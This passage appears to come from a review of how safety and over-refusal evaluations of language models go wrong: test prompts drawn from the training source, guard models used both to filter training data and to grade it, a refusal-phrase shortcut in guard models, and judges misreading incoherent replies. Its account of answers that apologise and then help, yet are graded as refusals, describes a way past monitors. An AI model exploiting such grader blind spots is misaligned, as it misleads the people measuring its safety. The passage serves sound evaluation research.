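Some tests share prompts with the training data, as in Lu and colleagues' XSTest result. They rightly describe it as in-distribution, meaning that the test prompts come from the same source as the training data, but other researchers may use the figure without that label. XSTest has also been public since 2023, so its prompts could be in newer models' pretraining data.

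A more common problem is testing on new prompts from the same source as the training data. *C-ΔΘ* takes 700 training and 500 test examples per category from one public data set. *EVOREFUSE* uses a single search method to produce both a training set and a test set of look-alikes. Such tests can show that a model hasn't just memorised its examples, but not that it would cope with requests from people who write differently. Li and colleagues' model, for instance, made far more false refusals on public tests than on prompts from the process that generated its training data.

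Kumar and colleagues measured how much their tests differed from their training data. They converted the prompts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and trained a classifier to tell training prompts from test prompts. An AUC of 0.5 means the classifier does no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means it separates the two sets perfectly. The AUC was 0.503 for two random parts of the training data, and between 0.964 and 0.998 for the three public tests of harmfulness. The public prompts therefore clearly differed from the training prompts, though the difference could be partly in style.

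The same experiments show how much a test drawn from the training source can miss. Kumar and colleagues compared ordinary preference training with training in stages from easy to hard. They counted how often the model gave the safe answer a higher probability than the unsafe one on held-out pairs from the training source.

| Model | Held-out pairs, ordinary and staged | Harmful answers on public tests, ordinary and staged |
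|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 88.9% → 90.0% | 22% → 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | 86.1% → 88.8% | 38% → 13% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 83.6% → 85.3% | 10% → 3% |

The two methods seem nearly equal on the held-out pairs, but on the other prompts Qwen3-8B gave almost three times as many harmful answers after one method as after the other. The kind of prompt may not fully explain this difference, because the two columns also use different measures.

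The choice of grader can also bias a test. Bianchi and colleagues trained their harmfulness scorer on a data set that overlaps with the questions used for their safety examples. They argue that this shouldn't matter because the test prompts come from elsewhere. They also used OpenAI's moderation service to grade models trained on OpenAI's answers, and acknowledge that this introduces bias.

The risk is greater if one guard model filters the training answers and also grades the test. Suppose that 10% of the "refusals" in the training data contain an apology followed by the requested help, and that the guard model classifies them all as refusals. A model that copies this mixture will help with 10% of harmful requests, but its measured refusal rate will be 100%. López-Ávila and colleagues used WildGuard in both roles, though they didn't measure how often it makes this mistake.

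Developers often test guard models on data that shares the assumptions of the training data. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) points out that developers usually train and test these models under a single policy with one fixed list of harms, as Meta did with the Llama Guard models. WildGuard's test uses the same categories and labelling scheme as its training data. A guard model can therefore do well on such a test even if it has learned the shortcut reported in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, which is to treat any refusal phrase as a sign of safety.

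Judges can also fail when the replies are unfamiliar. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small chat models on harmless tasks and tested them with 1,840 harmful requests from four benchmarks. After Qwen3-4B had learned to answer multiple-choice science questions, the share of its replies that Llama Guard rated harmful rose from 27% to 49%. This was largely because the model had lost the ability to write a sentence. Models trained on this task often replied to harmful requests with a single letter, and Llama Guard labelled many of those letters unsafe.

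The choice of benchmark or judge could reverse a conclusion. After training on school maths problems, Llama 3.1 8B gave fewer harmful replies than before on one benchmark and more on another. When the researchers trained a smaller Llama model on Alpaca, the share of harmful replies tended to fall from the first pass to the fifth, but compliance, as measured by a second judge, rose overall. The researchers recommend measuring how coherent the replies are alongside every safety score.
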